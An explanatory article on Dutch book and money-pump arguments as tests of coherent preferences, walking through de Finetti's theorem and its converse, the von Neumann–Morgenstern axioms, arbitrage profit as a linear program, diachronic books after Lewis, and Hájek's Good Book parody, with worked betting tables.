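# Avoiding sure losses and taking sure gains as a test of coherent preferences

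## What are sure losses and sure gains, and what do they have to do with coherence?

Decision theory studies how an agent's beliefs and desires bear on its choices. There, a set of bets or trades produces a *sure loss* if it leaves the agent worse off than making none of them, in every possible state of the world, and a *sure gain* if it leaves the agent better off in every state. Philosophers, statisticians and economists use sure losses and sure gains to test for coherence, which means roughly that an agent's beliefs and preferences fit together. An agent fails the test if it would accept a set that produces a sure loss. On a stricter version, it also fails if it would turn down a set that produces a sure gain. The agent is usually a person, but it can also be a firm or a computer program.

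### Paying $1.02 for a dollar

Suppose an agent thinks 51 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays one dollar if it rains tomorrow, and also for a ticket that pays one dollar if it does not rain. A bookmaker sells the agent both tickets, and exactly one of them will pay.

| State of the world | Rain ticket pays | No-rain ticket pays | Agent paid | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | $1.00 | $0.00 | $1.02 | −$0.02 |
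| No rain | $0.00 | $1.00 | $1.02 | −$0.02 |

The agent has paid $1.02 for a guaranteed dollar, so it loses two cents however well it forecasts. The figures come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a supplement to its article on Bayesian epistemology, but the rain is not in the original example.

A *state of the world* is one way things could turn out, and a list of states has to cover every possibility without overlap. The main *Dutch Book Arguments* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard form of a *bet*, which is a ticket that pays a fixed sum (the *stake*) if some claim is true and nothing if it is false. If the stake is S and the ticket costs q × S, the buyer gains S − qS when the claim is true and loses qS when it is false. In the rain example, S is one dollar and q is 0.51. An agent's *fair price* for a ticket is the price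 at which it is equally willing to buy or sell.

The agent's willingness to sell at its fair prices matters as much as its willingness to buy. Suppose those prices were 49 cents each. The agent would profit from buying both tickets, but the bookmaker can instead buy both from the agent for 98 cents, and the agent will then owe him a dollar tomorrow whatever the weather. The bookmaker can guarantee himself a profit unless the two prices add up to exactly a dollar. De Finetti's theorem extends this result from two tickets to any finite set of bets.

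A *Dutch book* is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together guarantee it a loss. The agent could also sell both tickets at 51 cents each, collecting $1.02 and owing only $1, for a sure gain of two cents. A *Good Book*, or Czech Book, is a set of bets, each fair by the agent's own prices, that together guarantee it a gain. The same 51-cent prices therefore make both a sure loss and a sure gain possible, which causes trouble for the argument later.

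A *dominated choice* is one that does worse than some available alternative in every state. For example, buying nothing dominates buying the two tickets. But a dominated choice is not always a sure loss. An agent that takes one free dollar when it could have taken two makes a dominated choice but still gains a dollar.

Each ticket looks harmless alone. By the agent's own probability for rain, the rain ticket has a 51 per cent chance of gaining 49 cents and a 49 per cent chance of losing 51 cents, which averages out to zero. The sure loss shows up only when the outcomes of the two tickets are added together.

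### Probabilities, preferences and behaviour over time

People apply the word "coherent" to stated probabilities, to preferences among options and to behaviour over time. An agent can be coherent in one of these senses but not in another.

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti applied it to probabilities. He treated a person's degree of belief in a claim as the fair price of a ticket that pays one dollar if the claim is true, and he called a set of these prices incoherent if someone could use them to make a Dutch book. The two 51-cent prices are incoherent in this sense. They imply probabilities for rain and no rain that add up to 1.02, but those probabilities must add up to 1.

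Preferences can be faulty even when nothing is uncertain. To *prefer* one option to another is to take it to be more desirable or more worth choosing. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, describe a Mr. S. who may become a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because in each case the prestige of the higher rank outweighs the $500 difference in pay. Yet he prefers assistant to full, because the $1,000 difference outweighs the rank. His department head charges him $25 to move from assistant to associate and another $25 to move to full. Since Mr. S. prefers assistant to full, he is then willing to return to assistant professor, having paid $50 to end up where he started. A *money pump* is a sequence of trades like this, each acceptable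 to the agent, that leaves it paying for what it could have kept for free.

Mr. S. may have had inconsistent preferences, or he may just have changed his mind between trades. Davidson and his co-authors recognized that choices happen one after another, so each could come from a momentary ranking that was perfectly sensible. They also saw that if a preference is nothing more than a choice, nobody can ever establish how a person ranks more than two options. They therefore proposed treating preferences as dispositions that last for some time, and choices as evidence for them. Economists of the "revealed preference" school do identify preferences with choice behaviour or dispositions to choose.

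An agent can also lose money for certain even though its probabilities are coherent at every moment. The following example is adapted from the encyclopedia's supplement, which uses letters instead of specific events. An agent thinks there is a 1/5 chance of snow tonight and, if it snows, a 1/2 chance that the school will close tomorrow. The agent also knows that it will put the chance of closure at 6/10 if snow falls. The bookmaker sells the agent, for 2 cents, a ticket that pays 10 cents if it snows. He also buys from the agent, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the school closes, with the deal called off if it doesn't snow. If it snows, he sells the agent a closure ticket at the new price of 60 cents.

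| State of the world | Snow ticket | Closure ticket sold at 50¢ | Closure ticket bought at 60¢ | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No snow | −$0.02 | called off | none | −$0.02 |
| Snow, school closes | +$0.08 | −$0.50 | +$0.40 | −$0.02 |
| Snow, school opens | +$0.08 | +$0.50 | −$0.60 | −$0.02 |

In effect, the agent sells for 50 cents what it knows it will buy back for 60, and the small snow ticket spreads the loss to dry nights as well. The bookmaker needs no inside information, because the agent also knows how its price will change.

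### The four axioms

The standard account of coherent preferences goes back to the 1940s, when the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out conditions on preferences among lotteries. A lottery is an option that yields each of several outcomes with a known probability, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with one prize. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the idea with an agent who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam.

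*Completeness* requires that, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Ranking Cardiff against Bangkok is easy, but it is less obvious that an agent must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. Having no view is different from judging the two to be precisely equal. Davidson and his co-authors similarly wondered whether it makes sense to ask if the Venus de Milo is better than *Don Giovanni*, and kept the axiom by applying it only to sets of options that the agent can compare.

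*Transitivity* requires that if an agent considers Cardiff at least as good as Bangkok, and Bangkok at least as good as Amsterdam, then the agent also considers Cardiff at least as good as Amsterdam. Mr. S.'s preferences violate this condition.

*Independence.* Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change the preference between them. An agent that prefers Cardiff to Bangkok also prefers a coin flip between Cardiff and a week at home to a coin flip between Bangkok and a week at home. The two gambles give the same result if the coin lands on "home", so they can differ only if it lands on the other side.

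*Continuity* means that if one option ranks between a better and a worse one, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as the middle option. LessWrong's *VNM Theorem* describes this as a probability that "hits any point between two gambles". Our traveller might be indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Someone who would not accept any risk of death, however tiny, for a better holiday violates continuity.

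Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is that an agent satisfies all four axioms exactly when expected utility *represents* its preferences. That means there is some way of assigning a number u, its utility, to every outcome, so that the agent always ranks lotteries by their probability-weighted average of u. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives the condition in symbols. For any lotteries X and Y, the agent finds X at least as good as Y if and only if

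Σ u(o) · pX(o) ≥ Σ u(o) · pY(o)

where o runs over the possible outcomes and pX(o) is the probability of o under X. An agent of this kind is an *expected-utility maximiser*.

If we assign 0 to Amsterdam and 1 to Cardiff, the traveller's indifference between Bangkok and a 3/4 chance of Cardiff fixes Bangkok at 3/4, since 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. If we assign 1 to Amsterdam and 5 to Cardiff instead, Bangkok gets 4, which is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. We can choose the zero and the unit freely, and the preferences determine everything else. A ranking alone carries much less information, because it doesn't settle which of two gambles has the higher average. Suppose we know only the order of four outcomes, and we label one pair 2 and 4 and the other pair 0 and 5. An even chance over the first pair averages 3, and an even chance over the second averages 2.5. If we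 change the 5 to 10, the order stays the same, but the second pair now averages 5 and the first still averages 3.

To count as a "maximiser" under the theorem, an agent only needs preferences with the right pattern. It doesn't have to calculate anything or want a quantity called utility. Utility also doesn't have to be proportional to money. Someone with $1,000 in savings can satisfy every axiom and still refuse to stake all of it on a 20 per cent chance of $10,000. That chance is worth $2,000 on average, but losing their last $1,000 matters more to them than the dollar average reflects.

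### The theorem and the argument

None of this mathematics tells anyone to be coherent. The encyclopedia's main entry separates the Dutch book theorem from the argument that philosophers build on it, which has four steps:

1. An agent whose degree of belief in a claim is q finds it acceptable to bet on or against that claim at a price of q per dollar of stake.
2. If its degrees of belief break the laws of probability, there are bets at those prices that together guarantee it a loss.
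3. So breaking the laws of probability leaves it open to a sure loss.
4. So it ought to obey them.

Step 2 is the theorem, and nobody disputes it. The argument also needs the converse, that prices obeying the laws of probability allow no such set of bets if the number of bets is finite. Lehman and Kemeny proved this independently in 1955. Without the converse, the advice in step 4 would be pointless, since obeying those laws might not prevent a sure loss.

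Critics dispute step 1 and the move from step 3 to step 4. An agent who is open to a sure loss may never suffer one, because the guarantee in step 2 holds only if the parties place and settle the bets. An incoherent agent can decline to bet, or may never meet a bookmaker clever enough to find the right combination. It might even make money. If a bookmaker takes the wrong side of the 51-cent tickets, the agent is certain to gain two cents. If the possibility of a sure loss counts against incoherence, the equally real possibility of a sure gain would seem to count in its favor. The philosopher Alan Hájek made this argument and also proposed a repair, which is to let the agent accept bets that are better than fair as well as bets that are exactly fair.

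Some defenders answer by assuming that the agent can't decline to bet. If it must post prices, and an opponent who wants its money then picks the stakes and the side, it does seem that it should post coherent prices. But it does not follow that its *beliefs* must match those prices. Suppose it has to price a ticket that pays a dollar if a logical claim is true, and the claim is too complicated for it to check. The claim is either necessarily true or necessarily false, so any price strictly between zero and a dollar exposes the agent to a sure loss. Its best move may be to pick zero or a dollar and hope, even if its evidence supports roughly even confidence. The safest price can therefore differ from the most reasonable belief, which is a problem for an argument that treats them as the same.

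Similarly, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not show that a rational agent must satisfy its axioms. Money-pump arguments are meant to show that. Gustafsson thinks they succeed for completeness, transitivity and independence, but that for continuity he has only something close to a money pump.

### Where the arguments came from

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote "Truth and Probability" in 1926, and it was published in 1931, after his death. Galavotti, in *The notion of subjective probability in the works of Ramsey and de Finetti*, credits it with the first definition of probability as degree of belief, apart from a hint by Émile Borel in 1924. Ramsey mentioned only in passing that somebody could make a book against a person who breaks the laws of probability, and scholars still argue over what he meant the remark to prove. De Finetti developed the subjective theory independently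 and had published it by 1930. His best-known statement of it is a set of lectures he gave in Paris in 1935 and published in 1937. Both men regarded incoherence as a kind of inconsistency, so the lost money is more a symptom of the problem than the problem itself. The 51-cent agent, for example, is inconsistent because it prices a certain dollar differently from two tickets that together guarantee a dollar.

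A 1955 paper introduced the money pump through the story of Mr. S., crediting the idea to Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation, an American research institute. Gustafsson traces the name "money pump" to a 1965 paper by Edwards, Lindman and Phillips, and he doubts that the 1955 paper was meant to argue from exploitation. Its text gives him some support. Before the department head starts collecting $25 payments, the paper objects that Mr. S. cannot choose rationally among the three jobs, because whichever he picks, he prefers another. The story then stops at the third offer, before Mr. S. has paid to get back to where he began.

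## Why must betting prices be probabilities if sure losses are to be avoided?

Pricing both rain tickets at 51 cents breaks the laws of probability, and a bookmaker can turn any other breach of those laws into a sure loss too. Write Q(A) for the agent's fair price, in dollars, for a ticket that pays one dollar if A is true. The laws are:

- *Non-negativity*: Q(A) is never below 0.
- *Normalisation*: Q(A) = 1 if A is certain to be true.
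- *Additivity*: Q(A or B) = Q(A) + Q(B) if A and B cannot both be true.

To prove the *Dutch book theorem*, we take each law of probability and show how to construct a finite set of bets that gives a sure loss to any agent whose prices break that law.

### A losing book for each law

Prices must be non-negative to avoid a sure loss. Suppose the agent's fair price for the rain ticket is −10 cents. The agent would then sell the ticket by paying the bookmaker ten cents to take it.

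| State of the world | Agent receives | Agent pays out | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | −$0.10 | $1.00 | −$1.10 |
| No rain | −$0.10 | $0.00 | −$0.10 |

*Normalisation.* A ticket that pays a dollar whether or not it rains is worth exactly a dollar. If the agent prices it at 95 cents, the bookmaker buys it, and if the agent prices it at $1.05, the bookmaker sells it. The agent loses five cents in either case.

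| State of the world | Agent sells at $0.95 | Agent buys at $1.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | −$0.05 | −$0.05 |
| No rain | −$0.05 | −$0.05 |

*Additivity.* Ada and Ben are running in a race with several other people, and only one runner can win. The agent's fair prices are 0.5 for "Ada wins", 0.4 for "Ben wins" and 0.8 for "Ada or Ben wins". The first two add up to 0.9, so the third is too low. The bookmaker sells the agent the separate tickets on Ada and Ben and buys the "Ada or Ben" ticket from the agent.

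| State of the world | Ada ticket, bought at 50¢ | Ben ticket, bought at 40¢ | "Ada or Ben" ticket, sold at 80¢ | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada wins | +$0.50 | −$0.40 | −$0.20 | −$0.10 |
| Ben wins | −$0.50 | +$0.60 | −$0.20 | −$0.10 |
| Someone else wins | −$0.50 | −$0.40 | +$0.80 | −$0.10 |

The two tickets the agent holds together pay exactly when the one it sold does, so the payouts cancel and only the ten-cent difference in price remains. If the "Ada or Ben" price were above 0.9, the bookmaker would reverse all three trades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how to construct these trades for arbitrary prices.

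### The converse

The argument also relies on Kemeny and Lehman's converse, that prices obeying the laws of probability allow no sure loss from a finite set of bets. In a survey chapter, also titled *Dutch Book Arguments*, Alan Hájek compares an argument without the converse to warning people that they will die if they break some rule, when they will also die if they keep it.

The idea behind the proof of the converse is short. If the prices obey the laws, we can read them as probabilities and use them to average the agent's results over the possible states. A one-dollar ticket bought at its fair price q averages zero, as the rain ticket did:

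q(1 − q) − (1 − q)q = 0.

Selling the ticket only reverses the signs, so each bet averages zero, and so does any finite set of bets. A set that lost money in every state would have a negative average, so no such set exists. This proof does not apply to the 51-cent agent because no single probability distribution gives both of its prices.

### De Finetti's theorem in matrix form

The three laws are awkward to apply to a short list of prices. Suppose an agent prices only "Ada wins", at 0.5, and "Ada or Ben wins", at 0.45. Additivity relates these prices to a third, for "Ben wins", which the agent hasn't stated. The agent still faces a sure loss if the bookmaker sells it the first ticket and buys the second from it. De Finetti's result covers any finite list of events, including lists that omit events like "Ben wins".

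Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, explain this with a matrix. They use *atoms* to mean the finest outcomes that can be distinguished using the events E₁, …, Eₙ that the agent has priced. The race has three atoms. The matrix M has a row for each event and a column for each atom, with a 1 where the event happens in that atom and a 0 where it doesn't.

| | Ada wins | Ben wins | Someone else wins | Agent's price p |
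|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ada wins" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "Ben wins" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| "Ada or Ben wins" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

A probability distribution π gives each atom a number that is zero or more, with the numbers adding up to 1. Multiplying M by π adds up the atoms in each event, so Mπ is the list of prices that π implies. De Finetti's theorem is that a list of prices p admits no Dutch book if and only if

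p = Mπ for some probability distribution π.

In the race, the first row sets Ada's probability at 0.5 and the second sets Ben's at 0.4. The value in the third row would then have to be 0.9, but the agent said 0.8, so no π fits.

*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments*, a post on the blog M-Phi, gives a geometric picture of this. Each column of M is a point in space, here (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0). The coherent price lists are the weighted averages of these points, which fill a triangle. The agent's list (0.5, 0.4, 0.8) lies off the triangle, and the nearest point on it is about (0.467, 0.367, 0.833). Subtracting that point from the agent's prices gives (1/30, 1/30, −1/30), which is a Dutch book in which the agent buys one thirtieth of a ticket on Ada and one thirtieth of a ticket on Ben, and sells one thirtieth of the combined ticket. The same subtraction works for any incoherent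 list.

### How much can a bettor guarantee?

A bettor who can win ten cents for certain can win ten dollars by multiplying every stake by a hundred. To compare one set of prices with another, we therefore have to limit the total stake. Let bᵢ be the bettor's stake on event i, positive if the bettor buys the ticket from the agent and negative if the bettor sells it. *Arbitrage profit* is the most that the bettor can guarantee per unit of total stake:

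ℓ(p) = max over b of [ min over atoms j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], where Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

The sum is the bettor's profit if atom j occurs. The inner minimum is the bettor's profit at the worst atom, and the outer maximum is the largest worst-case profit the bettor can get by choosing the stakes.

This is a *linear program*, a problem of maximising a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. The quantity to maximise is the guaranteed profit t, which can be no greater than the profit in any atom. Splitting each stake into a buying part and a selling part removes the absolute values. Andrews (2026) notes in *Revealed Rationality* that a computer can solve the program in time polynomial in the number of events and atoms, although n events can produce up to 2ⁿ atoms.

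In the race, the bettor does best by selling the two separate tickets and buying the combined one, with a stake of a third of a unit on each of the three. Every amount in the earlier table is then divided by three, so the bettor makes 0.1/3, or about 0.033, whoever wins.

No other set of stakes does better. Andrews and Sarkar prove that arbitrage profit always equals the largest single correction needed to make the prices coherent, if we choose the corrections to keep the largest as small as possible. The proof has three steps.

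1. Replace the worst atom with the worst probability distribution. The average of the bettor's profits under π can't be lower than the lowest of them, and π can put all its weight on that lowest one, so both minimums are the same. Hence ℓ(p) = max over b of min over π of b·(Mπ − p), where the dot means multiplying the entries pairwise and adding up.
2. Swap the maximum and the minimum. The minimax theorem permits this because the expression is linear in b and in π separately, and both range over closed, bounded sets without dents or holes. Now ℓ(p) = min over π of max over b of b·(Mπ − p).
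3. Fix π and find the best stakes. The entries of Mπ − p are the gaps between the coherent prices and the agent's. With one unit to stake, the bettor can't do better than to put all of it on the event with the widest gap, in the profitable direction. The inner maximum is therefore the size of that gap.

Putting these together,

ℓ(p) = min over π of [ max over i of |(Mπ)ᵢ − pᵢ| ].

In the race, lowering Ada's and Ben's prices by 1/30 each and raising the combined price by 1/30 gives about 0.467, 0.367 and 0.833, which are coherent. Correcting only the combined price would take a change of 0.1, three times as large. The bettor can't guarantee a profit of more than 1/30 per unit of stake, because the average profit under the corrected probabilities is at most 1/30 per unit, and a guaranteed profit can't exceed the average.

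The equation implies both the Dutch book theorem and its converse, because the right-hand side is zero exactly when some π fits the prices perfectly. It also limits how much a bettor can gain from rounding. Rounding coherent probabilities to four decimal places moves each by at most 0.00005, so a bettor can't guarantee more than that per unit of stake from rounding alone.

Arbitrage profit depends on which events the agent has priced, and it can only stay the same or rise as the agent prices more. It does not measure accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster certain that every stock price will rise by exactly 150 per cent is coherent.

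### What the theorem assumes

In the tables, losing a dollar is exactly as bad as gaining one is good, at every size of bet. People don't value money that way. Hájek mentions someone who needs a dollar for the bus home and will accept terrible odds for a chance to get it. De Finetti kept the stakes small to limit this problem, but Ramsey had already noticed that people may not care about very small amounts. We could settle the bets in utility instead, but utility is usually defined from axioms about preference that already imply probabilities, and if we accept those axioms we hardly need a Dutch book.

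The agent must also be willing to take either side of a bet at a single price. But the philosopher Darrell Rowbottom observed that the same price can suit one side better than the other, because a seller gets money now and may have to pay later, while a buyer pays now and may collect later. An agent with imprecise probabilities may not have a single price.

Brian Hedden, another philosopher, found a less obvious assumption in the link between belief and price. The encyclopedia explains that the argument defines a fair bet as one with an expected value of zero, and assumes that the agent's degrees of belief in A and in not-A add up to 1. Suppose instead that an agent believes in rain to degree 0.51 and in no rain to degree 0.51. A rain ticket at price q has an expected value of 0.51(1 − q) − 0.51q, which is zero when q is 0.5. The no-rain ticket also comes out at 50 cents. An agent with incoherent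 beliefs could therefore post coherent prices by pricing each ticket so that its expected value is zero. The theorem about prices still holds, but we can apply it to beliefs only if we assume part of what the argument was meant to prove.

The list of atoms must also be right. Someone who doesn't know that water is H₂O might sensibly price a ticket on it at less than a dollar, and would then lose money whatever happened, because the claim is true in every possible outcome. Hájek uses this example to argue that people can face some sure losses without being irrational. Defenders of the sure-loss argument often reply that it concerns ideal agents who know all the logical relations, or that it should count only losses that occur in every state the agent considers possible.

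Finally, the number of bets is finite. In a lottery that picks one whole number, with no number favored over any other, an agent that prices every ticket at zero can sell any finite collection of tickets without a sure loss. If it sells all of them, it collects nothing and is certain to owe a dollar. *Countable additivity* extends the third law to infinite lists and rules these prices out. But de Finetti and the statistician Leonard Savage both refused to make it a requirement of rationality, and believing that a lottery favors no number does seem consistent.

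Infinite books are also suspect in general. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne imagine that Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may eat as many as she likes, but God will expel her from the Garden if she eats infinitely many. She is better off eating any given piece, but eating them all is a disaster. Eve isn't inconsistent, so the fact that an infinite package is bad doesn't show that she misjudged any of its parts.

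### The package principle

Eve's problem also has a finite version. The additivity book requires three bets, and the agent has only told us that each is acceptable alone. To get a sure loss, we must also assume the *package principle*, that an agent values a set of bets at the sum of what it would pay for each. The philosopher Frederic Schick centred his 1986 objection to Dutch books on this principle.

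Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, separates two claims that are easy to run together:

value of the Ada ticket + value of the Ben ticket = value of the two tickets together = value of the "Ada or Ben" ticket.

Consistency requires the second equality, because the pair of tickets and the combined ticket pay the same amounts in the same circumstances. An agent that values them differently gives two values to one thing, which Armendt calls "divided-mind inconsistency". Schick denies the first equality. His agent values the pair of tickets at 80 cents, the same as the combined ticket. When the bookmaker offers all three bets at once, the agent sees that it would be paying 90 cents for something worth 80, and refuses. It pays 50 cents for one ticket or 40 for the other only when it is buying that ticket alone.

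Armendt's example shows how it can be sensible to accept either of two bets but not both. A man has $2. The bus costs $1, but he would rather take a cab for $6. He will risk $1 on a die showing six, to win $6, and he will risk $1 on it showing five. He won't make both bets, because if he loses both he has to walk.

Armendt replies that dollars don't measure everything this man values, such as the walk, so we should restate the bets in terms that do. If he still says that two losses together are worse than their sum, he must also reject the earlier assumption that the price he will pay per dollar of stake doesn't depend on the size of the bet. Doubling the stake on a single event doubles the possible loss, which by his own reasoning should feel more than twice as bad. His price per dollar would then change with the stake, and we couldn't use it to measure how strongly he believes something.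 Armendt concludes that this critic is rejecting the whole idea of measurable degrees of belief and hasn't found a mistake in the argument about them.

One might doubt, on Schick's behalf, that this reply saves the principle, and Armendt admits that it doesn't in one kind of case. Fear of combined losses explains why someone would value a package at less than its parts. But some people value a package at more than its parts, like the customer who overpays for one broad insurance policy instead of buying two narrow ones, and nothing in Armendt's reply rules that out. He falls back on the view that the Dutch book illustrates inconsistency, which requires assumptions that often hold but need not always hold.

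Bets can also interfere with one another for reasons unrelated to how the agent values money. Hájek imagines being confident that Labour will win an election and that his wife is in a good mood. She hates his betting on politics, so placing the bet on Labour makes the bet on her mood a worse one. *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* describes an agent that has already made a large bet that it will buy no more bets that day, so it has good reason to refuse every ticket at any normal price. We could exclude such cases, but then the theorem would no longer cover every breach of additivity. The package principle is harmless as a definition of the bettor's profit in the linear program, but it is a substantial claim about rationality when we use it to criticize somebody's beliefs.

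### Bets that can lose but cannot win

The converse theorem guarantees only that a coherent agent won't lose in *every* state. Suppose an agent sets a price of zero on a ticket that pays out if a meteor hits the town hall tonight, though it knows this could happen. It should then be willing to give the ticket away.

| State of the world | Agent receives | Agent pays out | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
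| Meteor hits | $0.00 | $1.00 | −$1.00 |
| No meteor | $0.00 | $0.00 | $0.00 |

The agent can lose a dollar and can't gain anything. Its prices are still coherent, since a probability of zero breaks none of the three laws, and the arbitrage profit is zero. The meteor ticket is therefore a counterexample to the stronger version of the converse in the M-Phi post, which holds that coherent prices rule out any set of bets that never wins and sometimes loses.

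Abner Shimony proposed a stricter condition in 1955 that does exclude such bets. An agent is *strictly coherent* if it obeys the laws of probability and is certain of a claim, given some evidence, only when the evidence logically entails the claim. Anyone who violates strict coherence is open to a set of bets that can lose but at best breaks even, which Hájek calls a "semi-Dutch Book".

Shimony's condition conflicts with the standard account of learning. On that account, an agent that sees snow becomes certain that it has snowed, although this is not a logical truth, so learning anything in this way violates strict coherence. John Earman considered this conflict a serious problem within Bayesian theory, which relies on both Dutch books and this account of learning. Hájek is less troubled by semi-Dutch books, because an agent that is certain there will be no meteor can consistently say that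 the possible loss doesn't worry it. An omniscient God would also be open to semi-Dutch books.

### Lewis's argument about changing one's mind

The usual rule for how an agent should change its prices when it learns something is *conditionalization*. If the agent learns E and nothing more, its new probability for A should be its old probability for A given E, written P(A | E).

De Finetti gave P(A | E) a meaning in terms of betting. It is the fair price of a ticket on A when the seller will refund the price if E turns out to be false. We can build the same bet from ordinary tickets. If the refundable ticket costs x, buy a one-dollar ticket on "A and E" and another ticket that pays x if E is false. These pay what the refundable ticket pays in every case, so the total cost must be the same:

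P(A and E) + x(1 − P(E)) = x, which gives x = P(A and E) / P(E), if P(E) is above zero.

An agent with a different price for the refundable ticket is open to an ordinary Dutch book.

The philosopher David Lewis devised an argument that extends this to changes over time, and Paul Teller first published it in 1973. In the earlier example of snow and the school, the agent planned to *raise* its price for closure too far after snow. Suppose another agent plans to lower it. It thinks there is a 0.4 chance of snow tonight and a 0.75 chance that the school will close if it snows. But it also plans to put the chance of closure at only 0.5 once snow has fallen. Today the bookmaker sells it three tickets:

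- For 30 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if it snows and the school closes.
- For 45 cents, a ticket that pays 75 cents if it doesn't snow.
- For 10 cents, a ticket that pays 25 cents if it snows.

Each price is fair by the agent's own probabilities. Together, the first two tickets are equivalent to a closure ticket that costs 75 cents, with the price refunded if there is no snow. If it snows, the bookmaker buys an ordinary closure ticket from the agent at the new price of 50 cents.

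| State of the world | Cost of the three tickets | Payout on the three tickets | Closure ticket sold at 50¢ | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No snow | −$0.85 | +$0.75 | none | −$0.10 |
| Snow, school closes | −$0.85 | +$1.25 | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Snow, school opens | −$0.85 | +$0.25 | +$0.50 | −$0.10 |

The agent buys at 75 and sells at 50, and the third ticket spreads the loss to nights without snow. In general, the loss is the probability of snow times the difference between the two closure prices, here 0.4 × 0.25. Brian Skyrms proved the converse, that an agent who plans to conditionalize is safe from such a strategy.

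Evidence doesn't always make the agent certain. A glance through a dark window might only raise the agent's probability of snow from 0.4 to 0.7. Richard Jeffrey's more general rule keeps the conditional probabilities fixed and weights them by the new probabilities of snow and no snow. If the chance of closure is 0.75 with snow and 0.1 without, the new chance of closure is 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.555. Philosophers have proved a similar theorem and converse for this rule.

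### Does a loss over time show irrationality?

Fewer philosophers accept Lewis's conclusion than accept the case for coherent prices at a single time. Bas van Fraassen objected that the bookmaker needs to know today what the agent will do tomorrow. If the agent has no plan and just finds, on waking to snow, that it now thinks closure is 50% likely, the bookmaker has no strategy to follow. Hájek answers that the bookmaker could still place the right bets by accident. That is true, but the agent's prices today would not determine which bets those are, so it is harder to see the loss as a sign of a fault in those prices.

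Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher argued that an agent who foresees the whole sequence of bets may refuse the first ones. Skyrms showed how the bookmaker could still guarantee himself a profit. Maher replied that making a dominated choice is irrational, but accepting a sure loss isn't always irrational, because sometimes every available option leads to a loss.

J. Dmitri Gallow found that even agents who conditionalize can face a sure loss if the possible pieces of evidence overlap. Lewis's argument assumes that they don't. For example, a coin is under one of three cups, each equally likely, and a friend who has looked will truthfully rule out either cup 1 or cup 3. Whichever cup the friend rules out, an agent who conditionalizes on the coin not being there will raise its probability for cup 2 from 1/3 to 1/2. The bookmaker can therefore buy a cup 2 ticket from the agent today for 33 cents and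 sell it back tomorrow for 50. The agent can avoid this loss by conditionalizing on the fact that the friend *said* it, because the friend will make only one of the two statements even though both could be true. Gallow reads Lewis as holding that an ideally rational agent's evidence always comes in non-overlapping pieces, but this makes the argument depend on a further claim about evidence.

David Christensen questioned whether it is a fault for an agent's earlier and later prices to disagree. If Jack prices a rain ticket at 30 cents and Jill prices it at 40, a bookmaker can buy from Jack, sell to Jill and keep ten cents, but this doesn't make either of them irrational. The same might be true of one person's prices on Monday and Tuesday. The best answer is that Lewis's agent already has both prices on Monday: 75 cents for a ticket on closure that is refunded if it doesn't snow, and a plan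 to charge 50 cents for a ticket on closure if snow is all it learns.

William Talbott's example of a woman who had spaghetti for dinner last night shows why the plan matters. She is 99 per cent sure of what she ate, but she knows that in a year she will have forgotten and will put the probability at 0.1, because she eats spaghetti about one night in ten. A bookmaker can sell her a spaghetti ticket today for 99 cents and buy it back next year for 10 cents, for a sure loss of 89 cents. Van Fraassen had used a diachronic Dutch book to defend the *Reflection Principle*, which requires people to defer now to the probabilities they expect to have later. Following it here would mean doubting what she ate last night because she will later forget it, which would be a worse mistake than anything the bookmaker can exploit. She expects to lose information, whereas Lewis's agent expects only to learn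 that it has snowed and already has a price for that case.

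## Must a rational agent also take every sure gain?

Reversing every trade in a Dutch book turns the agent's sure loss into a sure gain, as with the 51-cent tickets. In the race between Ada and Ben, the agent lost ten cents by buying the two separate tickets and selling the combined one, so it would gain ten cents by doing the opposite.

### Hájek's parody and its repair

Hájek parodies the Dutch book argument by concluding from this that a rational agent ought to break the laws of probability, because only incoherent prices make a sure gain possible. Nobody accepts that conclusion, but each step of the parody matches a step of the original argument, so anyone who defends the original has to find a difference between them.

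Each argument relies on a theorem and its converse. All four results are true if the agent accepts only exactly fair bets. Hájek's repair lets the agent also accept favorable bets, such as a ticket priced below its fair value.

| Result | Exactly fair bets only | Fair or favorable bets |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch book theorem: incoherent prices allow a sure loss | True | True |
| Its converse: coherent prices allow no sure loss | True | True |
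| Good Book theorem: incoherent prices allow a sure gain | True | True |
| Its converse: coherent prices allow no sure gain | True | False |

The wider rule adds bets without removing any, so an incoherent agent is still open to both kinds of book. A coherent agent is still safe from sure losses, because every bet it accepts has an expected value of zero or more under its own probabilities. But it can now make a sure gain. If it values one-dollar tickets on rain and on no rain at 50 cents each, it will buy both at 45 cents each, paying 90 cents for a certain dollar.

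The parody's case for incoherence was that it made a sure gain possible. But coherent agents can have sure gains too, so the parody fails. The Dutch book argument still works after the change, because coherence still protects against sure losses.

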